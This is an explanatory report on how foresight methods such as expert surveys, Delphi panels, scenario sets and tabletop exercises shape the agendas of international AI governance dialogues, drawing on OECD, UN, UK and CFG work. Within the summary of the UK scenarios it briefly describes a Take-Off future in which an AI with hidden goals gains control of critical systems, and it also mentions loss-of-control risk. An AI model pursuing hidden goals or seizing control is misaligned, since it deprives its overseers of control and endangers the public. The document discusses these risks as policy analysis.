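# Scenario and Foresight Methods for Setting the Agendas of International AI Governance Dialogues

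## Background: foresight methods and how AI dialogues get their agendas

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to inform present decisions rather than to predict. Governments, international bodies and research institutes use it partly to work out what international talks on artificial intelligence (AI) should discuss. On 7 July 2026, for example, the organisers of an exercise held alongside the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance invited diplomats in Geneva to rehearse their response to a shipping disruption caused by AI. The two-day Dialogue closed the same day.

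A scenario or foresight exercise could shape what governments later discuss, or it could interest its participants without affecting any agenda. Telling these outcomes apart requires some idea of what each method produces, who decides what a dialogue covers, and what would count as an effect.

### What the methods produce

People in the field use its basic terms loosely. *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, calls the whole field "futures" and reserves "foresight" for particular tools. In *Steering AI's Future*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) call the whole field "strategic foresight". They write that its aim is to "broaden and reframe" the range of developments planners consider, not to predict the future correctly. Yet they also count expert surveys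 that forecast dates for AI milestones among the foresight approaches, so foresight and prediction overlap in practice. Still, if the aim is to broaden what planners consider, evaluators need to look at how an exercise affected decisions and cannot simply check ten years later whether the future it described arrived.

In horizon scanning, a team reads widely for trends and weak signals (early hints of change that most people have not noticed yet) and compiles a list, with about a page on each. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for officials, suggests that ten scanners writing a page a week will have about sixty entries after six weeks. Scanners should include an item when in doubt, so the list is long and someone still has to sort it.

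A Delphi survey ranks issues by asking experts for their views, showing them the group's anonymous answers and letting them revise their own. The Government Office for Science describes a light version for 12 to 16 experts. In the first round, each expert names about ten issues. The organisers merge these into one list and send it back, and each expert picks the ten most important. In the third round, the organisers send out the issues picked most often, perhaps the top 40%, and the experts score them out of ten for importance and, if the organisers wish, for urgency. The organisers then average the scores. In this version the experts see what the group proposed and shortlisted, but they score only once, so nobody revises a score after seeing the others'. Averages can hide disagreement. If half the panel gives an issue ten and the other half gives it two, the mean is six, the same as if everyone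 had given it six. The Office also advises keeping an eye on low-scoring issues, since some may become controversial.

A scenario is a coherent narrative of one possible future, normally one of a contrasting set. Scenario writers start from critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the outcome but whose course is unknown. The most common method takes two independent uncertainties, draws each as an axis between two extremes, and writes a story for each of the four quadrants. The Government Office for Science did this for a project on reaching net zero emissions, with economic growth and technical progress on one axis and social cohesion and trust in institutions on the other. It gave the four scenarios names such as Slow Lane Society and Atomised Society. Two axes leave out a great deal. Morphological analysis is more thorough, because analysts list all combinations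 of the possible values of several factors and remove the inconsistent ones. The work grows quickly, since five factors with three values each already give 243 combinations. With either method, somebody has to choose which few futures to write up, and that choice largely determines what readers will later discuss.

In backcasting, participants start with a future they want, ask what would have had to happen just before it, and work back to the present. They then mark which of the necessary events they control and produce a dated plan of action. The method assumes that participants want the same future, which is usually achievable within a government department but often not at an international meeting.

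In a tabletop exercise, participants take roles in a facilitated discussion and respond to an unfolding fictional crisis. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, an exercise about artificial general intelligence and China, players played the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. An exercise directly produces a record of what the players decided, when, and on what information. Organisers usually draw more general findings from this record. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* identifies six issues that dominated discussion across three sessions, all about criminals exploiting a fictional state-backed AI model. One of these issues, the point at which AI-enabled cyberattacks become a national crisis instead of a routine problem, is already close to an agenda item.

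### Where scenario work came from

Herman Kahn brought the word "scenario" into planning in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, which then did research for the US military. Kahn wrote about the future as if he were living in it, and became notorious for using the technique to suggest that a nuclear war could be won. Around the same time, Gaston Berger was developing scenarios of desirable futures in France to guide public policy. Pierre Wack took the method into business strategy at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in 1971, two years before the oil shock showed why it was useful to consider more than one future. Wack wanted managers to see the world outside the company differently, and called the work "the gentle art of reperceiving". The method gained its reputation from Shell's experience, and most of the evidence for it, which is largely anecdotal, also comes from Shell.

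The Mont Fleur project in South Africa is more instructive for diplomacy because political opponents took part. Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* reprints the team's 1992 text with a later introduction by the team's facilitator, Adam Kahane, who came to the project from Shell. In mid-1991, after Nelson Mandela's release and before the first all-race elections, the economist Pieter le Roux was asked to organise another conference on the country's economic future. He assembled a scenario team instead. Its 22 members included people from the African National Congress (ANC), the Pan Africanist Congress, trade unions, universities and big business, all attending in a personal capacity. Over three workshops between September 1991 and March 1992, they cut thirty stories to nine and then to four, testing each for plausibility and internal consistency. In Ostrich, the government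 avoids a negotiated settlement. In Lame Duck, there is a settlement, but the new government is too constrained to act. In Icarus, a popular government spends beyond its means until the economy collapses. In Flight of the Flamingos, growth is slow and shared. The team published the four scenarios in a national newspaper and presented them to more than fifty groups, including the National Party, which was then in power.

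The list of participants includes no politician from the governing National Party, and Kahane regrets the absence of the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter at the time. National Party politicians therefore had no part in choosing the scenarios and were only an audience for them.

### The dialogues and who sets their agendas

A dialogue on AI governance is a one-off or recurring international meeting where participants discuss the subject but don't necessarily negotiate binding text. Several run in parallel. Governments have taken turns hosting AI summits since the British one at Bletchley Park in November 2023, most recently in India in February 2026. The OECD has a standing working party of national officials on AI governance and, as Perset and colleagues describe, partnered in July 2024 with the Global Partnership on AI, a body that brings together governments and outside experts.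 The UN Global Dialogue is the newest and has by far the widest participation. Its first session drew representatives of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that China wants to build an alternative set of institutions.

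All of these are mainly official. Diplomats call talks between governments track 1, talks between non-officials track 2, and talks that mix the two track 1.5. Unofficial meetings tend to be held alongside official ones. AI Safety Connect, for instance, meets every six months, alternating between the AI summits and the UN General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Many such meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may report what they heard but not the speaker's identity or affiliation. The rule helps people speak freely, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to trace an idea from the person who raised it to the government that later took it up.

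At the UN, setting a dialogue's agenda begins with a mandating resolution. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August, restricts the Dialogue to non-military matters, gives it up to two days a year and names seven broad themes, from capacity gaps to human rights. Within those limits, two co-chairs appointed by the President of the General Assembly, one from a developing and one from a developed country, "identify the main topics" and write the summary afterwards. The co-chairs for 2026 were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. A secretariat supports them within existing resources. The UN also ran a consultation in which states, companies, academics and civil society groups could submit views on the themes.

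Under these rules, no co-chair can put a finding about military AI on this Dialogue's programme, even if it is the most striking and persuasive result of a foresight exercise. A finding about incident reporting, for example, needs to reach the co-chairs, a delegation or the secretariat before the topics are chosen. The second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, offers an unusual opportunity because the General Assembly has told its co-chairs to seek agreement among governments on priority areas for international AI governance, taking account of contributions from other stakeholders. A good ranking of possible priorities would help them do this.

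Other dialogues set their agendas differently. An AI summit has no standing resolution behind it, and the host government largely chooses the themes. At the OECD, the secretariat drafts and the member governments approve. For example, three staff members wrote *Steering AI's Future*, delegates from several committees commented on it, and the Digital Policy Committee had to clear it before publication. In an unofficial meeting, the convener decides. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a day that ended in closed sessions for selected experts on two "urgent priorities": diplomatic routes to enforceable red lines for AI, and the institutions needed to prevent serious incidents. The organisers framed the sessions around these topics, so the experts' agreement that a listed topic is important would be weak evidence that they would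 have listed it themselves.

### What an exercise could contribute

An exercise can affect an agenda in four ways. It can add an issue that the dialogue would otherwise have missed. It can rank issues, so that some get more attention than others. It can change how participants describe an issue, which often determines who feels responsible for it. For example, a wave of AI-enabled fraud can be described as a matter for the police or for foreign ministries. Finally, an exercise can make later talks easier by building ties between participants or giving them a shared vocabulary.

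Each foresight method can be roughly matched to a contribution, such as horizon scanning to new issues and Delphi surveys to ranking, but Mont Fleur shows the limits of this matching. With its brainstorming and thirty stories, the process looked like one for generating new ideas. But Kahane, who facilitated it, writes in Global Business Network's edition that the ideas in the scenarios were not in themselves new, so by his account the project added little to the list of issues. Any contribution it made was of other kinds, mainly in how it described issues. The parties were already arguing over whether a coalition government should operate under vetoes, and the Lame Duck scenario reframed that argument as a question of how much a government can compromise before it stops functioning. Kahane also credits the project with creating informal networks among the participants, though he notes that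 such connections were normal in the many forums of those years.

Shared vocabulary may be the most attainable of the four for AI. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) finds near-term cooperation most feasible in areas such as incident reporting and common classifications of risk, partly because they develop "a common language of risk" without requiring anyone to share sensitive technical details. Shared vocabulary is also the least visible of the four in an agenda. Unlike a new item, which appears in the programme, a shared understanding between two delegations of what "serious incident" means may leave no written record.

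### Four levels of effect

Claims about influence conflate four levels of effect. Reaction means that participants valued the exercise. Learning means that their judgements changed. Use means that outputs entered a dialogue, for instance in its programme, a chair's paper or a delegation's submission. Result means that policy changed. These levels resemble Donald Kirkpatrick's scheme for evaluating staff training. Success at one level does not imply success at another. For example, diplomats can enjoy an exercise that changes none of their views, and a chair can copy a phrase from a report that didn't change anyone's judgement.

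There is some evidence of Mont Fleur's effects at every level, but less at the higher levels. On reaction, one participant recalled years later that the team had mapped the outline of a successful outcome. On learning, the evidence comes from an organiser speaking long after the event. Vincent Maphai, who had helped to set up the team, said that the exercise profoundly affected participants who went on to influential posts, according to a post on the South African blog site Thought Leader. There is more evidence of use. Kahane reports that at least one political party, which he does not name, reconsidered its approach to the constitutional negotiations in light of the scenarios. F.W. de Klerk, the National Party's leader, reportedly responded to the team's work with "I am not an Ostrich". The scenarios' vocabulary also lasted. According to Thought Leader, when team member Tito Mboweni became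 governor of the Reserve Bank in 1999, he assured listeners that "we are not Icarus".

None of this shows that the workshop had an effect. The post-election government was fiscally conservative, in line with the lesson of the Icarus story, but it had other reasons to be, and several of the team's economists might have reached the same view without the workshop. Kahane, who has reason to think well of the project, wrote in the Mail & Guardian around 2007 only that it "made some contribution" to the outcome. That seems about right, though it is hard to see how anyone could now determine how large the contribution was.

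The influence of scenario work on negotiations is hard to prove partly because of the method itself. Kahane holds that scenario work gets its power from being separate from formal negotiation, since people who are only telling stories can raise subjects that negotiators cannot. At Mont Fleur, an ANC member proposed an early story about growth through repression, which opened a discussion that had no place in ordinary party debate. But because of this separation, there may be no document connecting the workshop to the negotiations. The Government Office for Science warns its own officials that proving afterwards that an effect came from futures work "will be hard", and advises them to involve decision-makers from the start. This probably increases the work's influence but does not make that influence easier to prove, because a decision-maker who took part will usually have had other sources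 for the same idea.

With AI dialogues, most of the argument is about the level of use. A match between an exercise's findings and an agenda is weak evidence of use, because the UN Dialogue's seven themes are so broad that almost any civilian AI issue will match one of them, even if none of the organisers had heard of the exercise. A specific phrase, or an issue missing from earlier drafts, is much stronger evidence. Dates can settle some cases. For example, what diplomats rehearsed on 7 July 2026 cannot have shaped the topics of a meeting that ended that day, and the earliest UN session it could have influenced is the one in New York in May 2027.

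## Expert surveys that rank issues

Organisers of a dialogue usually have far more candidate issues than time to discuss them, and an expert survey is the most direct way to shorten the list. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures ran one in 2023, and the OECD published the wording of the questions and the rules for sorting the answers. Outsiders can therefore see how 131 items became three lists of ten, and which cuts were based on somebody's judgement rather than a score.

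### From 131 items to three lists of ten

By April 2023 the OECD secretariat was taking stock of expert opinion on AI's future milestones, risks, benefits and solutions. The Expert Group, 54 people from government, business, universities and civil society, first met that July. In its summary of the meeting, the OECD (2023) laid out a plan to take stock, choose priorities for the coming year, write scenarios about them, look for gaps in governance and make recommendations. The secretariat drafted survey items from its own research and earlier discussions, and members commented on the draft. The survey went out in August with 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions.

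Members scored every item twice from 0 to 10, once for importance and once for actionability. The OECD published both definitions in its account of the group's September meeting. Importance meant how important it is that governments focus on the item, considering both the size and probability of its impact. A four was a "somewhat important issue", an eight was among the most important issues for governments and the international community, and a ten was the most important of all. Strictly speaking, each respondent could therefore give only one ten. The definition also combines impact and probability in a single score, so an expert who expects a mild harm with near certainty and another who sees a small chance of disaster could both answer six.

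The OECD asked respondents to rate actionability from 0 to 10, judging how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if political will existed, preferably looking 10 to 20 years ahead. A score of 0 meant governments could do nothing meaningful, even together. A score of 5 meant success might be partial or uncertain, or might require unusual resources or extensive global collaboration. A score of 10 meant like-minded governments could almost certainly address the issue on their own.

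This scale is sensible for the OECD, whose members are fairly like-minded. It suits a universal dialogue much less well, because such a dialogue often lacks political will and hopes to build it. If an issue scores low because like-minded countries cannot handle it without their rivals, that is a reason to raise it at the UN, where those rivals take part.

The two average scores place each item in one of four quadrants. The secretariat first called them "low-hanging fruit", "dedicated attention needed", "nice to haves" and "not worth it", and later renamed all except "nice to haves". The three items below and their scores are invented, and they assume that both scales are divided at five.

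| Invented item | Importance | Actionability | Quadrant (final name) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common form for reporting serious AI incidents | 8.2 | 7.5 | Policy opportunities |
| Verified limits on the largest training runs, accepted by every major AI power | 8.8 | 3.0 | Heightened attention needed |
| A standard label for AI-edited holiday photographs | 2.5 | 8.4 | Nice to haves |

An item that scored low on both scales would fall under "not high priority". For agenda planning, the incident form is ready for officials to draft. The limits on training runs need a longer political discussion, probably over several meetings. The photograph label can go to a standards body.

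To find material for scenarios, the secretariat took the top 20% of items by importance and kept those that were also in the top half of the actionability scale. Applied to all 131 items, the first condition leaves about 26. In the invented example, the second condition removes the limits on training runs, although they have the highest importance score of the three. From the actual survey items that met both conditions, Hamish Hobbs of the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit presented six desirable and six undesirable futures. Several are opposites, such as strong technical tools for safe AI and a lack of such tools. One undesirable future was international competition driving a race to the bottom on safety, so the actionability condition did not remove every subject that depends on rivals. Hobbs was working from early results, and some scores changed as more members replied.

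By June 2024 the list had shrunk slightly, to 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to the OECD's summary of the group's fifth meeting. The secretariat had also drafted a report on the top ten of each. Members could comment on the draft before it went to the OECD's working party of national officials. The final version, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), came out on 14 November. A summary post, the OECD's *AI's potential futures*, lists its contents in this order:

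| Benefits | Risks | Policy priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Faster scientific breakthroughs | Sophisticated cyberattacks | Clear rules, especially on liability |
| Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | Bans or limits on harmful uses ("red lines") |
| Less poverty and inequality | Competitive races | Disclosure by developers |
| Progress on problems such as climate change | Misaligned objectives | Risk management throughout a system's life |
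| Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power | Curbs on competitive races |
| Better production and distribution of information | Incidents in critical systems | Investment in safety research |
| Better healthcare and education | Surveillance and loss of privacy | Preparing workers for disruption |
| Better jobs | Governments unable to keep up | Empowering civil society |
| Empowered citizens and civil society | Opaque systems and unclear accountability | Preventing excessive concentration of power |
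| Transparent, accountable institutions | Greater inequality | Policies aimed at particular benefits |

The post's ten priorities only partly match the survey results. An earlier chapter, the OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), names five solutions that members agreed were the most important. Liability rules, red lines and safety research reappear in the post largely unchanged. Disclosure also reappears, but in the survey it meant that an AI system should tell people it is an AI, whereas in the post it means that developers should reveal how they built and tested their models. The fifth solution, controlled training and deployment of high-risk models, has no entry of its own in the post, and the closest match is risk management. People rewrote the items between the scoring and the published list, which is normal in drafting, so a delegate who quotes the ten priorities as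 "what the experts ranked highest" slightly overstates the result.

### Variance and what to debate

A mean doesn't show how much experts disagree, so the OECD also calculated the variance of each item's scores, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose ten experts score two more invented items for importance. The first item gets two sixes, six sevens and two eights, and the second item gets six tens, two threes and two twos. Both means are 7, but the variance is 0.4 for the first item and 13.6 for the second.

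These items should get different treatment on an agenda. Nearly everyone thinks the first is important but not a top priority, so a chair could circulate a text in advance and give it a short slot. On the second, six experts think nothing matters more and four think it matters little, so a compromise text that treated its importance as a seven would represent nobody's opinion. The second item needs a debate, which should begin by finding out whether the two camps disagree about how likely the problem is, how bad it would be or what the words mean.

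The choice of statistic can change the order of the list. The two items tie on mean score, but the second ranks higher if organisers use the share of experts who gave at least an eight, which is 60% for the second item and 20% for the first.

Variance can also mislead, because its maximum depends on the mean. On a scale from 0 to 10, it can reach 25 when the mean is 5 but only 9 when the mean is 9. The most disputed items will therefore tend to come from the middle of a ranking, and keeping only the top 20% by mean importance will tend to discard them. An organiser who wants to identify both priorities and debates should draw up a separate list for each.

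In *The future of artificial intelligence*, the OECD reports that some respondents rated loss of human control over AI among the most important risks, while others rated it among the least important. Yet respondents ranked a closely related item, the absence of robust methods for aligning AI systems with human values, among the most important risks. Experts who disagree about whether humans will ever lose control of AI can still agree that current alignment methods are inadequate. This suggests that organizers could put a disputed subject on an agenda by seeking agreement on the technical gap and scheduling a separate debate on the feared outcome.

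The OECD group's published list of risks includes misaligned objectives but has no separate heading for loss of control. At the June 2024 meeting, co-chair Francesca Rossi proposed that the group examine its disagreements, using loss of control as the example, to help policymakers understand the different sides. By November, according to the OECD's summary of the sixth meeting, discussion had settled on writing scenarios about AI capabilities and their effects on particular sectors. Members were still asking how the group's publications could reflect disagreement, and one suggested showing the distribution of responses instead of relying on consensus.

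### What the members criticised

At the September 2023 meeting, members who had filled in the survey warned that readers might mistake low actionability for low priority, when it only meant that action would be hard. The secretariat promised to clarify this in its reports. The warning was justified, because the secretariat used actionability to decide which important items would feed into the scenarios.

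Members also suspected that people favour what they already know. Some said that AI safety is something people can grasp, which might explain why answers in that area were stronger and why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits. Such a bias is a serious problem for a foresight exercise. The secretariat replied that later work would be narrower and use hypothetical scenarios to ground people's thinking. These scenarios may help members imagine unfamiliar developments, but they were developed from the highest-scoring items in the same survey, so they could also repeat its bias.

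Another complaint was that the survey had covered the impact of AI much more than the speed of change, which matters because governments can cope better with a gradual shift than with a sudden one of the same size. The OECD promised separate forecasting work on time horizons. In June 2024, its foresight unit was preparing an exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind to compare experts' probabilities for future AI developments with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record who need not know much about AI.

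Some members found the survey too long for a wider audience. With two scores for each of 131 items, a full response required 262 judgements, and the last fifty probably got less thought than the first. The OECD recorded no specific reply to this point.

Others wanted to do more with the disagreements. One proposal was to survey the same people again later to see whether they had changed their minds. The secretariat said it would consider whether this was feasible and useful. Unlike a full Delphi survey, this one had no second round of scoring, so it did not measure learning. Another proposal was to debate a disputed topic until everyone accepted a description of the dispute as fair. The secretariat answered that members would receive drafts of any publication to check that it described the debates fairly.

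### Other panels and other questions

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, includes the results of the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, an expert survey that ran from 13 to 25 May 2024. The Secretary-General's technology office invited experts from its own and the advisory body's networks, then added more through referrals, particularly from regions that such discussions often leave out. The 348 respondents, from 68 countries, rated their concern about 14 areas of harm on a five-point scale from "not concerned" to "very concerned".

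The office asked whether harms in each area would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. It did not ask what governments should discuss. An expert who expects AI to transform employment in ten years, but not before, could honestly tick "not concerned" for labour.

Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation and impersonation, ranked first, with 78% of the UN's experts concerned or very concerned. It was followed by the use of AI in armed conflict by states (75%), inequalities arising from control over AI (74%) and malicious use by non-state actors (72%). Fewer than half were concerned about unintended autonomous actions by AI systems or unintended interactions between them. The OECD panel's members had put the lack of alignment methods near the top. These results don't show that the two panels disagreed, because they answered different questions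 over different periods.

The UN also broke its results down by region and gender, which shows how far the ranking depends on who answers. Half the respondents were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia. They were most concerned about information integrity, with an average score of 4.28 out of 5, while respondents from the rest of the world were most concerned about state use of AI in armed conflict, at 4.20. Women were more concerned than men in all 14 areas, and the gap was widest for human rights violations, where women averaged 4.12 and men 3.49.

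The office asked in a free-text question who in particular might be harmed. Of the 188 people who gave meaningful answers, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities. The advisory body took these answers as support for framing risks by who is vulnerable as well as by type of harm. A survey can therefore contribute to how a dialogue describes its issues as well as how it orders them.

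A later UN survey, conducted for a report on global risks of every kind, used preparedness as its second scale instead of actionability. The UN asked more than 1,100 people in 136 countries which risks were most important and which ones multilateral institutions were least prepared for, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank. Preparedness is arguably a better second scale than actionability for choosing topics for an international meeting, because it highlights gaps that the participating institutions might fill, while actionability favours problems that some governments could already handle without them.

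The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, studied the narrower question of how to govern the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human ability across most kinds of task. It first collected written and spoken views from 55 experts. A second panel then rated possible rules and institutions for governing AGI in a real-time Delphi survey, which has no separate rounds, so respondents can return and revise their answers for as long as the questionnaire is open.

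Collecting views first lets experts raise issues that an organiser's list would have missed, and the Delphi stage lets them react to each other, which the OECD's single round of scoring did not. But the Millennium Project chose AGI as its subject in advance, and the OECD's group was divided over how much attention AGI should get. At the June 2024 meeting, several members wanted a dedicated workstream on AGI, while others said it already received too much attention. A panel that rates only ways to govern AGI cannot show that AGI should come before other issues, such as disinformation, on a general agenda.

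### What a ranking can show

A good ranking can support a shortlist. In the Pulse Check, information integrity, armed conflict and inequalities were among the top four concerns for men, women, the Western group and respondents outside it, although the order varied. An organiser can therefore say with some confidence that these concerns are widely shared among experts in the UN's networks, but has much less reason to insist that one of them should come first. The results do not represent AI experts in general, because the UN did not draw a random sample. The OECD's results are even harder to generalise, and its account of the September meeting omits the number of members who replied.

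A ranking cannot determine whether a particular dialogue should take up an issue. Armed conflict ranked second in the UN's own survey, but the Global Dialogue's mandate, adopted a year later, excludes military matters.

It is also difficult to trace an agenda back to a ranking. The clearest recorded use of the OECD group's work was within the OECD. In November 2024, co-chair Michael Schönstein told a meeting of the group's members that their scenarios had been a key input to a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group on the future of global AI governance. At the November meeting, members also heard the results of a new survey, in which 166 people from the OECD's wider expert network gave their views on risk thresholds for advanced AI. The presenters noted that the AI summit in Seoul that May had highlighted the importance of thresholds. In this case, the subject was on the official agenda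 before the experts gave their views, and they did not rank it.

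## Published scenario sets

A ranking scores issues one at a time, but a dialogue may have to deal with several that interact. Very capable AI controlled by two companies poses different diplomatic problems from equally capable AI that anyone can download. Scenario writers try to describe such combinations. Three organisations have published scenario sets that follow AI to 2030 or slightly beyond, with enough detail about their methods for outsiders to see which futures they removed by rule and which by judgement.

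### How the UK chose five futures

The UK's Government Office for Science wrote its first set of AI scenarios quickly in 2023, partly to inform the Bletchley summit that November, and published the report, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, in April 2025. The team began with five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each one, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 possible combinations.

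The team then used morphological analysis to test each outcome against every other. Testing pairs saves work because ruling out a pair also rules out every combination that contains it. With five two-way uncertainties, one incoherent pair removes eight of the 32 combinations. According to a later report, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), these checks left 13 combinations, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

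Eight futures passed the checks but did not make the final set. The experts were choosing a varied and instructive set, so their votes are not evidence that they thought these five futures likely.

In June 2026 the Office worked with the AI Security Institute and the UK's technology ministry to replace the set. It kept the uncertainties almost unchanged but added a sixth, labour displacement, because peer reviewers had objected that the old heading for use mixed up how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. The team scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. The table shows how the scores changed from 2023 to 2026, with a single number where there was no earlier score. A high score for displacement means AI replaces many workers.

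| 2026 scenario (closest 2023 scenario) | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (AI Disappoints) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 1 | 3 → 3 |
| Open Frontier (AI "Wild West") | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 3 | 2 → 2 |
| Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy (AI Disrupts the Workforce) | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 4 | 1 → 1 |
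| Take-Off (Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge) | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 5 | 2 → 1 |

AI progress slows in the scenarios Slow Burn and Open Frontier. Disruption is small in Slow Burn, while in Open Frontier capable open models spread widely and attackers generally outpace defenders. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same AI capabilities but very different outcomes. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and allies agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate and unemployment reaches recession levels. In Take-Off, AI automates AI research, and an AI with hidden goals gains control of critical systems during an arms race.

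The Office explained its main changes. It raised adoption in the workforce scenario from 3 to 5 because AI cannot displace workers on a large scale unless many firms adopt it. It merged a fifth scenario from 2023, Unpredictable Advanced AI, into Take-Off because the two overlapped, which is largely why Take-Off's security score fell from 4 to 1. It added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities.

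The scores are too rough for arithmetic. Slow Burn scores 3 for access in its own description but 2 in the annex that explains the changes. The scale has also changed. A capability score of 1 now means AI substantially more capable than in 2026, so Open Frontier's fall from 3 to 1 doesn't mean the Office expects weaker AI than before.

### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a larger grid for the scenarios it completed in April 2025. Its team listed 25 parameters that could alter major decisions about AI and kept nine, aiming for a set that was as causally independent as possible. Each became a yes-or-no question with a written definition. For example, automated AI research counts as achieved if AI agents can make the whole research and development process at least three times faster. A multilateral agreement requires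 at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, to adopt a binding framework that restricts the development of models above some threshold.

Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG removed many of them with rules about pairs and triplets of answers, and two of these rules show how the arithmetic works:

- CFG excludes an escalating race between the US and Chinese governments if AI research has not been automated. This fixes two answers and leaves seven free, so it removes 2⁷ = 128 combinations.
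- It excludes a clear front-runner together with a narrow US lead over China and no multilateral agreement. This fixes three answers and leaves six free, so it removes 2⁶ = 64.

Combinations that break both rules have five fixed answers and four free ones, so there are 2⁴ = 16 of them. Subtracting both 128 and 64 counts these 16 twice, so the number left is 512 − 128 − 64 + 16 = 336.

CFG describes two more rules, and applying all four removes a little over half of the grid, leaving 210 combinations. CFG then used discussion and judgement to narrow these to about ten types, grouping similar futures and asking which were "must-have" scenarios. The published version, *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Although CFG worked with nine parameters, it introduces the scenarios to readers with just two variables, whether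 progress is fast or gradual and whether development is concentrated or dispersed. This is close to the ordinary two-axis method.

The rules also rest on judgement, even the one about the front-runner, which looks like pure logic. CFG excludes the combination in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. In that case the front-runner cannot be American, but it could be Chinese. CFG therefore drops, without saying so, every future in which a Chinese developer leads by at least a year and there is no agreement, which some delegations might want to discuss.

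CFG justifies the arms race rule by arguing that AI would probably not become a national security priority without the rapid gains from automated research. That is debatable, since governments can race because of what they expect a technology to do. The UK's Open Frontier scenario describes roughly this kind of future, with slow AI progress and a world largely split into American and Chinese spheres.

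CFG writes that its rule on powerful open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, leaves out scenarios without large-scale misuse because misuse matters more for policy, not because the benign case is unlikely. As formally stated, however, the rule excludes open models with *inadequate* guardrails, which is the case CFG wanted to keep. The count of 210 is still correct because either version removes a quarter of the grid. The error shows why makers of scenario sets should publish their rules, as CFG did, so that others can check them.

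### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) is narrower, describing only how capable AI might become. The team interviewed nine technical experts. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which had earlier ranked risks and benefits, reviewed the drafts. The paper fed into the International AI Safety Report 2026.

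Nine OECD indicators define the scenarios. They range from language and problem solving to robotic intelligence. Each indicator has five levels, and level 5 is roughly human performance. In late 2024 the best systems were at level 2 or 3 on all nine. The paper also extrapolates the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need.

| Scenario | Indicator levels in 2030 | Assumption about task length | Software tasks, mid-2030 |
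|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 2 or 3, as in late 2024 | Doubles once, then stops | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Language 4, the rest 2 or 3 | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Six at 4; social and physical skills at 3 | Doubles every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Seven at 5; the two physical skills at 4 | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | Over a month |

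The 24 days are full 24-hour days, so they represent 576 hours of human work, or more than three months in a full-time job. Hobbs and colleagues admit that the 10% acceleration is "relatively arbitrary". The same scenario would arrive in 2027 with a 30% acceleration and in 2034 with 3%.

Because AI may improve unevenly, each scenario has two variants. In one variant, Forgetful AI, progress continues in most areas but memory and learning lag, so AI systems also remain poor at social interaction. Such variants are more useful for planning than a single scale from weak to strong, since an AI system that cannot remember its users raises different questions from one that cannot handle objects.

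### What a dialogue could take from them

International cooperation is a variable in the UK and CFG sets but not in the OECD's, where Hobbs and colleagues mention policy and geopolitical fragmentation only as influences on the speed of AI progress. The OECD scenarios can help participants in a dialogue discuss how much time governments have, or which capabilities would make an existing agreement obsolete. They don't describe what countries do to each other, so a chair would have to add that.

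The UK and CFG also mean different things by cooperation. In the UK's 2026 set, strategic competition and military AI remain even at the top score, and countries only have to agree on shared governance standards. Augmented Growth gets this score although its standards are shared mainly among allies and compliance with international baselines is partial. CFG's agreement is binding and includes China. The UK's version is more useful for a meeting on incident reporting or common standards, and CFG's is a better starting point for one on limits to AI development.

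Both sets include a scenario in which governments cooperate after AI incidents. In Augmented Growth, earlier accidents and misuse have pushed governments to work together, and CFG's Diplomacy scenario includes a major AI incident that sharply slows the growth of AI training. Organisers who find this sequence plausible could put on the agenda what governments should agree before an incident, so that a text is ready when there is political will. But the sequence is an assumption, and the two groups of writers who made it were not fully independent. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, advised both.

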